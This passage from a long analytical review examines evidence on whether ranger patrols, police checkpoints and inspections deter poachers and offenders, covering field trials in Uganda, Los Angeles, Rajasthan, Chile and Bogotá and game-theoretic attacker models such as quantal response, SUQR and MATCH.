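| Queen Elizabeth | 1 year | 1 year | −8.559 | 2.159 | −0.306 |

Murchison Falls is about twice the size of Queen Elizabeth and has its own patrols and poachers. Each of its three results closely matches one from Queen Elizabeth, which would be a remarkable coincidence, especially since two of the matches are between different time intervals. The researchers may have run the same data twice or mislabelled some results. Until someone explains the match, it is safer to treat the study as evidence from one park.

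The evidence for displacement is weaker still. A gang that works along a valley for several months leaves snares in neighbouring cells, so a find in one cell predicts finds in the cells around it even if no poacher has reacted to a patrol. The attractiveness term accounts for places that always have more poaching, but not for temporary clusters. The paper also says that the effect is strongest among the closest neighbours, in a block of 3 by 3 cells, but its largest coefficient is for the 7 by 7 block (0.562, compared with 0.399 for 3 by 3 and 0.383 for 5 by 5).

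Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*, examine the question again using only data from Queen Elizabeth National Park. They report that the coefficients on current and past effort are statistically significant (*p* < 0.05), but they report no significance test for the coefficients on neighbouring cells. Those coefficients have changed to 0.696, 0.392 and 0.518, and the largest is now the one for the closest neighbours.

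The 2021 paper describes the neighbour term as past patrol effort, whereas the 2020 equation used past finds. Yet the cell's own coefficient in the 2021 results, about −0.097, matches the 2020 coefficient for past finds, while the coefficient for past effort was −0.077. It is therefore unclear which variable the researchers used. If it was effort, clustering could still explain the result, because rangers often return to the area around a recent find.

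The researchers also used this model of deterrence and displacement to simulate how wildlife would fare under different patrol plans. The simulation is useful for comparing plans if the model is right, but it isn't further evidence that patrols deter poachers.

### Other parks

Researchers elsewhere have found less deterrence, or none. In *Do armed field-rangers deter rhino poachers?* (2017), Barichievy, Munro and colleagues compared rhino poaching in a South African protected area with rangers' positions, recorded every three minutes for two years. According to Phil Martin's summary for the database Conservation Evidence, poaching was more likely in places that rangers visited more often and was unrelated to how long they stayed. The researchers suggest that easy access may bring both rangers and poachers to the same places, so the correlation need not mean that patrols attract poachers.

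Comparing changes over time avoids some of that problem, because a place that is always easy to reach doesn't become easier to reach when patrols increase. Dobson and colleagues proposed plotting the change in finds per unit of effort against the previous change in effort. If patrols rise by 20 km from January to February, and finds per kilometre fall from 0.10 in February to 0.08 in March, the graph has a point at (20, −0.02). If patrols deter poachers, the points should slope downwards.

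The method was tested on simulated parks. In some, the heaviest patrols reduced poaching by 20 percent, and in others patrols had no effect. Poaching could also rise or fall by up to 50 percent for reasons unrelated to patrols. Simple plots of finds per unit of effort against effort sometimes showed deterrence that wasn't there and sometimes missed it. Plots of the change in finds per unit of effort against the change in effort reliably distinguished parks with deterrence from those without. When deterrence was present, the fitted line explained 89 percent of the variation on average.

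This success depended on knowing how quickly poachers respond. When the researchers averaged patrol effort over five periods instead of using the correct delay, the share of variation the line explained fell to 10 percent. The share also fell when evidence of poaching lasted, to 65 percent if half of the undetected evidence survived from one period to the next and to 2 percent if 90 percent survived. Wire snares can last for many months, so monthly snare records are among the least suitable data for the method. Sightings of people are better in this respect because a person is detectable only while present.

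Dancer tried the method on real records of 7,082 patrols in four unnamed parks in Africa and Southeast Asia. More patrolling was followed by fewer snares in one park and fewer sightings of people in two others. In a 2019 doctoral thesis, Dancer had also found an effect on snares at only one of four sites.

These results come from 24 regressions, one for each combination of four parks, two types of evidence and intervals of 14, 28 and 42 days. Three were statistically significant, all in the direction of deterrence, which is somewhat more than the one or so expected by chance. But the effect on snares appeared only at 28 days and had the opposite sign at 42 days. Two of the three effects disappeared when the analysis counted every snare or person instead of the number of cells containing any.

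The estimated effect sizes are also hard to believe. In one park, covering an extra 1 percent of the area was estimated to cut the rate of cells with people by 0.039, which is more than the average rate of 0.034. Dancer calls the findings weak support for deterrence and notes that the method can't show whether poachers stopped, moved elsewhere or changed tactics.

### Using a field test as a natural experiment

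A newer approach uses the PAWS trials at Murchison Falls, which increased patrols in some blocks for reasons other than the rangers' own suspicions. In the undergraduate thesis *On the Effect of Ranger Patrols on Deterring Poaching*, Guo (2022) used this increase to study deterrence. In the conference poster *Patrols Deter Poachers*, Guo, Xu and Perrault (2022) then matched places that had similar amounts of patrolling before the trials but different amounts during them. They estimated where poaching had occurred, allowing for poaching that rangers miss, and compared the matched places after the trials.

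Each extra unit of patrolling lowered the odds of poaching by about 27 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 44 percent. An undated talk abstract on OxTalks, Oxford University's events site, gives a larger estimate from 12 years of records at Murchison Falls, where an extra kilometre of patrol in a square kilometre reduced the probability of poaching in the next month by 45 percent. The abstract also puts the estimated gain in deterrence from better patrol allocation at up to 46.6 percent, which might save the park $300,685 a year.

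The trials provide the best available evidence that patrols reduce later poaching in the places they visit, because the trials gave rangers an outside reason to go there. The evidence is still weaker than a randomised experiment would provide, because the researchers chose the blocks by predicted risk. Matching therefore has to remove any difference between risky and safe places that affects future poaching. The poaching data are also partly estimates that depend on a model of how detection improves with effort. Unless the analysis counts only snares set after a patrol, the removal of existing snares can look like deterrence.

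The size of the effect remains uncertain. The 2020 study of Queen Elizabeth National Park implied that about 1.4 km of extra patrol in a cell over three months lowered the odds of a later find by 7 percent, whereas the other estimate is a 45 percent reduction from 1 km. The parks, periods and methods differ, but the two estimates would lead a manager to opposite decisions about hiring more rangers.

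Prediction models are also starting to distinguish poaching from its detection. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (2025), which studies the same two parks, treats the presence of poachers as a hidden variable and accounts for how hard rangers searched each month. This should make its maps less likely to label an unpatrolled cell as safe. But the model can use past patrols to forecast poaching without showing that those patrols changed it.

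### What would measure deterrence better?

The first improvement would be to have a separate team count snares independently of patrols, searching randomly chosen plots with equal effort. O'Kelly and colleagues recommend repeated counts at many sites, which don't require matching individual snares between visits. Matching would mean leaving real snares in place for a second team to find. WildCRU, another Oxford conservation group, describes a project that surveys snares at Murchison Falls on a systematic grid.

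Such surveys need to be large. Each search of all 22 plots in the Cambodian experiment found about 23 snares on average. If the number of snares fell by 30 percent, the same search would find about 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that fall, researchers would need to find roughly 150 snares in the first survey, which would mean searching about 140 plots at the same density. Clustered snares would require even more plots.

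To separate deterrence from removal, searchers also need to know when poachers set each snare. Counting new snares shows whether poachers are still setting them, however many old ones rangers have removed. Only one of Dancer's four parks recorded whether snares were new or old.

Varying patrols at random would correct for rangers' tendency to go where they expect poaching. A park could draw lots each month to decide which blocks receive extra patrols, while maintaining a minimum level in every block. Later differences between the blocks would reflect either the patrols or chance, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. Randomised trials of law enforcement have used this approach in other settings.

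The comparison blocks must be far enough from the patrolled blocks that displaced poachers don't end up in them. Suppose two neighbouring blocks have 20 snares each, and extra patrols in one make poachers move five of its snares next door. The counts become 15 and 25. An analyst who compares the blocks will report 40 percent fewer snares where patrols increased, though the total is still 40. If the analyst also counted snares in a buffer zone around each patrolled block, and used comparison blocks farther away, they would find five fewer snares in the block, five more in the buffer and no overall benefit.

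*The effect of warning signs on the presence of snare traps* shows how even one comparison area can help. In a Ugandan rainforest, the share of patrols that found snares fell from one year to the next in the area with signs, but didn't change significantly in the area without them. A forest-wide decline therefore can't easily explain the result. But with only one area of each kind, something else that happened in the area with signs could have caused the drop.

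Poachers may also leave the park altogether. Dobson and colleagues point out that records from inside a park can't distinguish hunters who have moved to unprotected habitat nearby from those who have stopped. Surveys of surrounding land, interviews with hunters and counts of meat in markets could help, but these have their own biases. Moore and colleagues note that people may hide illegal hunting for fear of being reported, and that market surveys don't show where the meat came from.

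Counting animals avoids some of these problems. *The evidence base for ranger patrol effectiveness in conservation* (Rytwinski, Pickles and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody had systematically examined the evidence that patrols reduce threats and help wildlife recover. WildCRU's project uses long-term records of African wild dogs in Zambia to test whether removing snares helps their populations. If the dogs recover, snare removal could be the cause even if nobody was deterred, but a manager who wants to protect the dogs would still consider that a success.

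Research on dehorning rhinos shows what can be learned from better outcome data, though dehorning removes the reward for poaching instead of increasing the risk. The University of Oxford's *Study finds dehorning rhinos drastically reduces poaching* (2025) describes a comparison of reserves with and without dehorning, before and after it took place. Dehorning 2,284 rhinos in eight reserves reduced poaching by 78 percent and used 1.2 percent of the rhino protection budget. However, UCT News reports that poachers may have moved to populations that still had horns, so a full measure of the benefit would have to include rhinos killed elsewhere.

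## Which experiments give the adversary time to adapt?

Patrol records don't measure deterrence well, partly because rangers choose where to walk and remove the snares they find. Researchers can avoid this problem with an experiment that changes patrols in some places or periods but not others. But if the experiment ends before offenders notice the change, it measures only how well the new patrols work against offenders who have not yet adapted.

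### Twenty-one days on the Blue Line

The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department tested TRUSTS, which schedules ticket inspections on the Metro, on five patrols. Something interrupted the schedule on four of them. An officer who stops to write a ticket misses the next train, and the rest of the plan may then be useless. *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) describes a version that has an instruction ready for every station and time, so that delayed officers can get a new schedule on a phone.

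In July and August 2013, researchers compared game-theoretic patrol schedules with random ones on the Blue Line, which has 22 stations. Two officers patrolled for up to two hours each weekday. The game-theoretic schedules favoured trains and stations with more riders, while the random ones gave every available move the same probability. The researchers didn't tell the officers which kind of schedule they were following.

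| | Game-theoretic | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 11 | 10 |
| Minutes of patrol | 855 | 765 |
| Passengers checked per half hour | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Captures per half hour | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Captures per 100 passengers checked | 16.0 | 15.7 |

Officers made 63 percent more captures (warnings, citations and arrests) under the game-theoretic schedules, but they also checked 59 percent more passengers. About 16 percent of checks led to a capture under either type of schedule, so almost all of the gain came from checking more people.

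That is useful to a transit agency, but it doesn't require game theory. Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge that officers who stood at the most crowded stations might have done as well or better. They had no time to test this, but expected such a plan to fail once riders knew where the officers were. A short trial that counts captures could therefore make a plan look better than it is if the plan works only until riders learn it.

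The comparison has other weaknesses. Officers who thought their current location was a waste of time could choose a better one and use the phone to get a new schedule from there. They did so on eight of the ten days with random schedules and never with the game-theoretic ones. This helped the random schedules, but it also suggests that officers could tell the two kinds of schedule apart. The researchers found the difference in captures statistically significant by treating each half hour as independent, although half hours from one patrol share the same officers and day. The paper is also inconsistent about how often the schedules changed. The main text says weekly, which would leave only four or five separate periods to compare, but a footnote says on alternate days.

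### How long would riders need?

Delle Fave and colleagues say that riders didn't have time to observe the schedule and respond to it, so the trial in effect tested the schedule as a maximin plan. The trial provides no evidence about the response that the Stackelberg model predicts.

The patrols lasted 27 hours and checked about 4,300 passengers, on a rail system with about 300,000 riders a day, so few riders can have met them even once. If a commuter made two trips every weekday, with a 1 percent chance of inspection on each, the chance of meeting no inspector over 21 weekdays would be 0.99⁴², or about 66 percent. If a new schedule doubled the inspection rate, that chance would be 43 percent. A commuter who met no inspector would have little idea which rate applied. Over a year of 500 trips, the commuter would expect 5 inspections at the lower rate and 10 at the higher one, a difference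 many people would notice. Riders who warn each other would learn faster.

A longer trial of the same design wouldn't have measured how riders respond to each schedule, because both schedules ran on the same line and regular riders would have reacted to the mixture. The researchers would have needed to run the schedules on different lines, or run each one for months and discard the data from the first weeks after every change. Delle Fave and colleagues suggest a controlled trial of perhaps a year, but say that agencies usually avoid long experiments because such trials interfere with everyday security.

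*Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) describes a one-day counter-terrorism exercise, also held on the Metro. Eighty officers protected ten stations, following schedules written by people in the first session and by software in the second. Observers rated security higher in the second session on 11 of 12 questions. But nobody played the attacker, and the officers had already practiced for one session before they used the software's schedules.

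### Drink-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

Drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan had months to respond to a police crackdown on drunk driving. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston, 2019) reports a randomised trial of checkpoints there, where police had almost never tested drivers for alcohol. A pilot in autumn 2010 covered 40 police stations. The main trial, from September to November 2011, covered 183 stations serving about 30 million people. According to *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, 123 of the 183 stations ran checkpoints and the rest served as a comparison group.

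Before the draw, each station's chief named the three best roads for catching drunk drivers. Some stations then always used the best road, and others rotated among the three. The researchers also drew lots for the number of checkpoints a week (one, two or three) and the date the checkpoints would end. All checkpoints ran from 7 to 10 pm.

During the crackdown and the 90 days after it, stations with checkpoints had 17 percent fewer accidents at night than the comparison stations and 25 percent fewer deaths. In the main text, these figures cover all stations with checkpoints, although the abstract attributes them to rotating checkpoints. Rotating checkpoints alone reduced night accidents by 29 percent and deaths by 30 percent. Fixed checkpoints had much smaller effects that could be due to chance. The difference between the two policies was statistically significant for accidents but not for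 deaths.

The number of drunk drivers caught helps explain why. If drivers hadn't reacted, fixed checkpoints should have caught more than rotating ones, because they were always on the best road. They did catch more for the first two weeks where police checked once a week, but they had no advantage even in those weeks where police checked two or three times a week. After six weeks, the stations that checked the same road most often were catching the fewest drivers per night, while rotating checkpoints showed no such decline.

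Many drivers must therefore have learned to avoid the fixed checkpoints within two weeks. A police chief who checked once a week and compared catches over those two weeks would have chosen the fixed checkpoints, the policy that had no significant effect on accidents.

The researchers also wanted to know how many people were still driving drunk on roads that police hadn't been checking. In the final week, they had police at every station, including the comparison stations, set up one checkpoint on the second-best road. Police stopped cars at random or at regular intervals instead of picking out suspicious ones. The researchers could do this only once, because the checkpoint would teach drivers that police might check that road. Stations that had already been running checkpoints caught 67 percent fewer drunk drivers than those that hadn't. The estimates imply that the effect would take about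 91 days to wear off.

Surprisingly, the drop also appeared at stations that had checked only the best road. Duflo and colleagues suggest that drivers who met a checkpoint there assumed the second road was risky too, and that some moved to the third. That explanation comes mainly from their model of how drivers learn. The test for displacement was also smaller than planned, because only 109 stations carried out the final check.

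Daytime accidents rose in the areas with rotating checkpoints during the crackdown, perhaps because some drinkers started earlier. Day and night accidents combined did not change significantly. Only about a third of accidents happened at night, so a 17 percent fall at night would reduce the total by about 6 percent, which is hard to detect. The trial is good evidence that night accidents fell, but weaker evidence that total accidents did.

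### The effect of what drivers already believe

Duflo and colleagues used their model to look for the best way to schedule 20 checkpoints over 90 days. They estimated that drivers at first expected a crackdown to last about three days, which matched senior officers' accounts of earlier traffic campaigns. For drivers with that expectation, the best plan spread the checkpoints over 82 days and put 35 percent of them on the most popular road. If drivers already knew the police's habits from long experience, the best plan was a 21-day burst with 75 percent of the checkpoints on that road.

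A trial among people who have never encountered a defence may therefore lead planners to choose the wrong plan for a place where the defence is routine. The model's specific numbers are less reliable than this general conclusion. When the researchers ran their main accident analysis on data simulated from the model, fixed checkpoints did slightly better than rotating ones, the opposite of what happened in Rajasthan.

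### Illegal fish in Chile

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, an overfished species, every September while the fish reproduce. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) tested ways of enforcing the ban in 2015. Hake is mostly sold at street markets by groups of vendors who move between neighbourhoods on set days. The experiment included all 106 groups outside Santiago in five regions and assigned 83 to receive inspections. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

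The researchers scheduled inspections predictably for some groups and varied the day for others. They also assigned some groups one visit a week and others two. Separately, they tested a campaign of letters, flyers and posters asking consumers not to buy hake in September.

Twenty-nine mystery shoppers measured sales by trying to buy hake. Inspections reduced the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake by 18 percentage points compared with markets that had neither inspections nor the campaign. But some vendors had begun hiding hake in coolers, or putting it on ice and claiming they had frozen it in August, before the ban. Inspectors were more lenient about "frozen" fish, although many vendors told the shoppers it was fresh. The reduction in stalls selling any hake, including hidden or "frozen" fish, was 13 points and no longer statistically significant. Fines alone would have overstated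 the inspections' success, because they could fall when vendors found a better excuse.

| Policy | Change in share of stalls selling any hake | Cost of policy | Cost per fish saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable inspections | −6 points | $62,900 | $13.11 |
| Unpredictable inspections | −19 points | $69,190 | $4.51 |
| Two inspections a week | −7 points | $99,614 | $17.79 |
| One inspection a week | −16 points | $53,476 | $4.13 |
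| Consumer campaign | −13 points | $16,214 | $4.98 |

Unpredictable inspections had about three times the effect of predictable ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.036). They cost 10 percent more because inspectors had to be available on more days. The cost per fish for predictable inspections is very uncertain, since they may have had no effect.

The evidence on frequency is weaker. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak argue that a second weekly visit backfired because vendors learned the inspectors' weaknesses sooner. After four visits, nearly every vendor still selling hake was hiding it or claiming that it was frozen. But the gap between one and two visits a week could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.28). In their simulation, frequent inspections do better at first, worse between periods 12 and 24, and better again after that. A trial that ended between periods 12 and 24 would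 therefore favour less frequent inspections, even though they do worse in the long run.

The share of stalls selling hake fell by 36 points during September even in the markets with neither policy. An agency that only compared the share before and after its inspections would have wrongly attributed this fall to them.

After seeing the results, the Chilean government expanded the consumer campaign rather than the inspections the next year. The best inspection schedules saved fish at a slightly lower cost, but Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak thought officials were right to expect that vendors would find new ways around inspections.

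### Displacement in Bogotá

*Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2016 experiment in Bogotá that gave criminals eight months to adapt to heavier policing. The researchers and the city randomly assigned 1,919 high-crime streets to doubled police patrols, better municipal services such as lighting and clean-up, both, or neither. Many criminologists believed that policing a high-crime street also makes the streets around it safer.

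The researchers found modest benefits on the treated streets, but crime, especially property crime, appeared to move to neighbouring ones. In a 2019 working paper, Blattman and colleagues said they could rule out a fall in total crime of more than 2 or 3 percent. They also found suggestive evidence of a 5 percent fall in homicides and rapes across the city. One explanation they offer is that people with a lasting motive, such as thieves who need money, will look for another street, whereas people who attack in anger may not. Poachers, smugglers and terrorists all have lasting motives, so the property crime result is probably the better guide to how they would respond.

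Small changes on many streets can cancel a large change on a few. Suppose extra patrols prevent 2 crimes on each of 100 streets, and 1,000 streets nearby each gain an average of 0.2. The total hasn't changed, but an increase of 0.2 crimes per street is very hard to detect. *Pushing Crime Around the Corner?*, a 2017 draft by Blattman and colleagues, said that the spillovers outweighed the direct effects, while the published abstract says more cautiously that crime "appears to displace".

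Spillovers also make it harder to judge whether chance could explain a result. Streets near many treated streets have similar exposure to displaced crime, so they aren't independent observations, but they also don't fall into separate groups that a standard formula can handle. Blattman and colleagues call this "fuzzy clustering" and use randomisation inference instead of a standard formula. They repeat the original lottery thousands of times on a computer, assuming the patrols had no effect, and count how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one.

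### Metal detectors and other kinds of terrorism

Adversaries can also change methods. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and hijackings fell sharply over the next three years. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied how other attacks changed, using quarterly counts of international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. Their statistical model predicts the count of each type of attack from recent counts of all types, then estimates how the counts changed when governments introduced a new policy. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations increased.

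*Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, an article from Enders's university, the University of Alabama, describes the shift from hijackings to other complex attacks as one for one. Even so, the detectors may have saved lives, because a hijacking can endanger hundreds of people and a kidnapping usually endangers a few. An evaluator therefore has to add up the harm from all the attacks, not just count them.

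This was not an experiment, and airports installed the detectors over a short period, so something else that changed in the early 1970s could have caused part of the shift. A review summarised by Public Safety Canada accepted that metal detectors reduce hijackings and may displace terrorism to other methods. It also found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures.

### How long should a trial last?

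A trial should last longer than the adversary takes to learn. Researchers can estimate how long that is by reporting the effect week by week. In Chile, the gap between the effects of one and two inspections a week was still growing at the end of September, a sign that vendors hadn't finished adapting. The ban lasted only a month, so to study them for longer, the researchers would have had to repeat the trial the following year, with vendors who remembered the first one. In Rajasthan, researchers kept collecting accident records for 90 days after the checkpoints stopped, which also showed how slowly drivers went back to their old habits.

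The main drawback of a long trial is that some areas keep the inferior policy for longer. This is easiest to justify when nobody knows which policy is better and both use the same resources, as with fixed and rotating checkpoints. It would be wrong to continue once the results clearly favoured one policy and the other was causing deaths. But researchers who stop as soon as one policy does better may choose one that adversaries haven't adapted to yet. They can reduce this risk by deciding in advance how long adversaries will have to adapt and what evidence would justify stopping early.

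### What should researchers randomise?

In Bogotá, researchers randomised which streets received extra patrols. This design measures how patrols affect a street and its neighbours, but criminals also respond to the rule that decides where patrols go. To compare rules, researchers have to assign each rule to a separate population, as was done with police station areas in Rajasthan and groups of vendors in Chile. The areas need to be large enough that most offenders stay inside one of them.

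This makes a trial much larger. Suppose a city has 20 districts of 50 streets each, and randomises by district. If the correlation between crime on two streets in the same district is *ρ*, the 1,000 streets provide as much information as

1,000 / [1 + (50 − 1)*ρ*]

independent streets. With a *ρ* of only 0.1, that is about 170. A transit system with a handful of lines, or a country with a few major ports, may never have enough separate populations.

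Another problem is that police may not fully carry out the assigned policy. Police in Rajasthan carried out only about 63 percent of the scheduled checkpoints, and a smaller share where the schedule was most demanding. Stations that skip checkpoints may differ from those that don't, so it is fairer to compare stations by the policy they were assigned. This measures the policy as police carry it out, which may be less effective than the policy carried out in full.

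### Measuring harm without relying on the patrols

Captures and fines have the same weakness as rangers' finds, so a trial needs an outcome recorded by someone other than the enforcers. The Rajasthan trial used accident reports, though these didn't say whether a driver was drunk, and the Chile trial used mystery shoppers. On the Metro, surveyors could have checked the tickets of randomly chosen passengers, without fining anyone, to estimate the fare evasion rate under each schedule.

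Independent measurement needs its own staff, and it can require deception. The vendors in Chile didn't know they were in a study, because telling them would have spoiled it. The researchers never gave the government the names of the vendors or markets where shoppers bought illegal hake. That seems fair when the offence is selling fish and the alternative is to use a survey to catch the people it studies. But an evaluator who found someone preparing a bombing would have to report it, even if that ruined the trial.

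### Leaving room for displacement

Researchers also need to check whether harm has moved, for example to neighbouring streets, other times of day or other kinds of attack. As in the wildlife parks, the comparison areas have to be out of displaced offenders' reach. In Chile, only 23 groups of vendors had no inspections, and about half of those groups worked within 10 km of an inspected one. Some vendors in these nearby markets began hiding or freezing hake, but none in the more distant markets did. Separating the nearby groups from the distant ones left only about a dozen unaffected groups, so the estimates of spillovers were very imprecise.

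Displacement raises an ethical problem that a larger sample doesn't solve. If extra patrols push burglars into the next street, the people who live there face more burglaries because of a trial they may not know about. Researchers should track crime in those streets during the trial, and the city should be ready to send patrols there if crime rises sharply.

For airports and ports, the objection to switching protection off remains, and attacks are too rare for counting them to be useful. But an agency that can equip only a few sites at a time can draw lots among sites with similar risks to decide the order, without withholding protection it could have provided. The sites still waiting serve as the comparison group, so each stage has to last long enough for adversaries to notice and respond before the next one begins.

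## Should a defence be scored against the attacker it predicts or the worst one?

When attacks are too rare to count or a field trial would take too long, developers have to score a defence against an imagined attacker, and the score depends on which attacker they imagine. Some researchers argue for a realistic attacker, because people make predictable mistakes and a defender who ignores those mistakes wastes patrols on attacks nobody will attempt. Others distrust any model of attackers' behaviour. A plan that exploits attackers' habits leaves gaps where the model predicts no attacks, and attackers who learn will find them. These researchers prefer a plan that guarantees a minimum level of protection whatever the attacker does.

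The two sides are not separate camps. The computer scientist Milind Tambe co-wrote the main papers on both.

### Attackers who make mistakes

Quantal response, the attacker model in PROTECT, turns each target's average payoff into a probability of attack. If *Gᵢ* is the attacker's average payoff at target *i*, the probability that the attacker chooses that target is

*qᵢ* = exp(*λGᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*λGⱼ*)

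where the sum covers all the targets. The rationality parameter *λ* sets how strongly the attacker favours better targets. At zero the attacker chooses at random, and as *λ* grows the attacker comes closer to always choosing the best target.

In the two-target game, where A is worth 6 and B is worth 3, a patrol that divides its time evenly gives the attacker an average payoff of 3 at A and 1.5 at B. The attacker chooses A 68 percent of the time if *λ* is 0.5, 82 percent if it is 1 and 95 percent if it is 2. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling *λ*, so a value estimated in one game may be wrong for another.

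### How PROTECT's developers chose *λ*

An and colleagues had no record of terrorists' choices from which to estimate *λ*. Coast Guard experts on terrorist behaviour advised allowing for a broad range, so the researchers used values from 0.5 to 4. With the payoffs for Boston, an attacker with a *λ* of 0.5 would choose almost at random, and one with a *λ* of 4 would nearly always pick the same target. The team computed plans for different assumed values and calculated how each would do on average against attackers drawn evenly from the range. The plan that assumed 1.5 did best, so that figure is a compromise between possible attackers rather than an estimate of how rational terrorists are.

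The researchers then simulated attackers with *λ* values from 0 to 6. PROTECT's plan did better than a plan for a perfectly rational attacker at values from 0.5 to 4. Because the game is zero-sum, the plan for a perfectly rational attacker is also the maximin plan, so the gap between the two is what the defender loses by using maximin against an imperfect attacker. PROTECT's lead must disappear at some higher *λ*, because no plan can do better than maximin against a perfectly rational attacker.

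Boat crews sometimes get called away, so the researchers also changed each target's coverage at random by up to 10 or 20 percentage points. With these errors, PROTECT's plan beat the maximin plan at every *λ* they tested. The maximin guarantee holds only if the patrols follow the plan. A maximin plan tends to leave several targets tied as the weakest, so a shortfall at any of them makes the worst-case attack more damaging. In the two-target game, if coverage of A falls by 10 points, an attack there yields 2.6 instead of 2.

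These simulations favour PROTECT because every simulated attacker followed the formula that PROTECT's plan assumes. Researchers needed experiments to find out whether people follow it.

### Limiting the damage

Maximin avoids modelling the attacker, but it ignores what the attacker wants. *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) proposes a compromise called MATCH. The defender plans for the attacker to choose the best target, but limits the loss from any other choice to at most *β* times what the attacker gives up by making it. If *β* is 1, an attacker who gives up 0.1 can reduce the defender's payoff by no more than 0.1. Setting *β* to 0 gives the same guarantee as maximin, while a very large *β* gives the Stackelberg plan.

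An older method, COBRA, considers every target whose payoff to the attacker is within a fixed distance of the best, and plans for the one that would be worst for the defender. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) develops the same idea. This approach gives the defender no protection if the attacker mistakenly chooses a target whose payoff is just below the cutoff.

The three-target example from Korzhyk and colleagues shows the disadvantage of each method. The attacker gets a payoff of 1 for reaching any uncovered target, while the defender gets 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker at the first, second or third target.

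| Plan | Coverage of the three targets | Defender's payoff if the attacker picks the first | The second | The third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Worst target within 0.1 of the best | 37%, 37%, 27% | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| MATCH with *β* = 1 | 46%, 31%, 23% | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Maximin | 55%, 27%, 18% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The perfect attacker chooses the third target under every plan, though under the Stackelberg plan that target is only tied for best. To get maximin's guarantee, the defender gives up almost half of what the Stackelberg plan could gain against an attacker who picks the third target.

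Bulinski and colleagues showed how often Stackelberg plans depend on a favourable tie-break. They also proved that the possible loss is rarely negligible when the defender's payoffs vary widely. Their theorem concerns payoffs drawn at random, so it doesn't strictly cover most security games, where many payoffs are identical because a patrol at any other target leaves the attacked one equally exposed. It is still a good reason to check how much ties matter. Taylor and colleagues did this for ARMOR and found that ties hardly mattered.

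### Trying the plans on people

Pita and colleagues tested MATCH against a plan based on quantal response, with 363 people playing 8,823 games online. For each of eight gates, players saw the payoffs and the chance that one of three guards would be there, then chose a gate to attack. They could earn more by choosing well. MATCH did significantly better than the quantal response plan in 44 of the 104 sets of payoffs and significantly worse in 6.

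Quantal response had predicted the players' choices poorly, with significant differences between predictions and choices in 83 of the 100 games the researchers checked. They re-estimated *λ* for 15 games and got values from 0.01 to 1.39. With the new values, MATCH still did better in 8 of those games, and neither plan clearly won the other 7. But the researchers had picked all 15 from games MATCH had already won, so the retest doesn't show how much a better estimate of *λ* would help in other games.

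Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, answered with a better model. Subjective utility quantal response, or SUQR, replaces the average payoff in the formula with

*Ûᵢ* = *w*₁*xᵢ* + *w*₂*Rᵢ* + *w*₃*Pᵢ*

where *xᵢ* is the target's coverage, *Rᵢ* is the attacker's reward for succeeding there and *Pᵢ* is the penalty for getting caught, a negative number. A perfectly rational attacker would multiply the payoffs by their probabilities instead of adding everything up, but people may rely on a simpler rule of thumb.

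The researchers estimated the weights from 33 people's choices in ten games, with *λ* set to 1, and got −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. Ten extra percentage points of coverage therefore deterred players as much as losing 2.7 points of reward, on a scale that went up to 10. The new model's predictions were consistent with players' choices in 51 percent of the test games, compared with 8 percent for ordinary quantal response.

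They then compared SUQR-based plans with MATCH, using 22 sets of payoffs each time. The experts in the table were current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit.

| Players | Targets | SUQR plan significantly better | No clear difference | MATCH significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 8 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts | 8 | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, original weights | 24 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
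| Online workers, new weights | 24 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The SUQR plan's advantage was smaller when the researchers used weights from one group or game to predict choices in another. The advantage recovered in the larger game after they re-estimated the weights from 388 choices made there.

MATCH also improved when the researchers gave it the SUQR model and used that model to tune *β*. The SUQR plan then won only 5 games to MATCH's 3. Much of the SUQR plan's original advantage must have come from extra information about how people choose, which a cautious planner can also use.

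### Five rounds against the same people

Players in these experiments had little chance to adapt, because the researchers kept each plan the same and didn't refit it to the players' choices. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) invited people back for five rounds over two or three weeks. Players acted as poachers in a park of 25 cells, 9 of which had a ranger at any time. A map showed the chance of meeting a ranger in each cell, and players chose where to set a snare.

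The researchers recruited a separate group for each method, and about 38 people per group finished all five rounds. Every group faced a maximin plan in the first round because there was no data yet. For most groups, the researchers then fitted a model to the choices so far, computed a new plan and asked the same people to play again. One group faced maximin in all five rounds.

Three of the models were versions of SUQR. The basic version used one set of weights for every poacher, a Bayesian version allowed for different kinds of poacher, and a robust version was based on the worst kind seen so far.

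All three versions did significantly worse than maximin in the second round. In one park, the defender's average payoff was −5.26 with the basic version and −0.18 with maximin. In another park, the basic version overtook maximin in the third round but took all five rounds to make up for its earlier losses. The other two versions never made up their losses. The Bayesian version, which the original PAWS software used, did worst overall.

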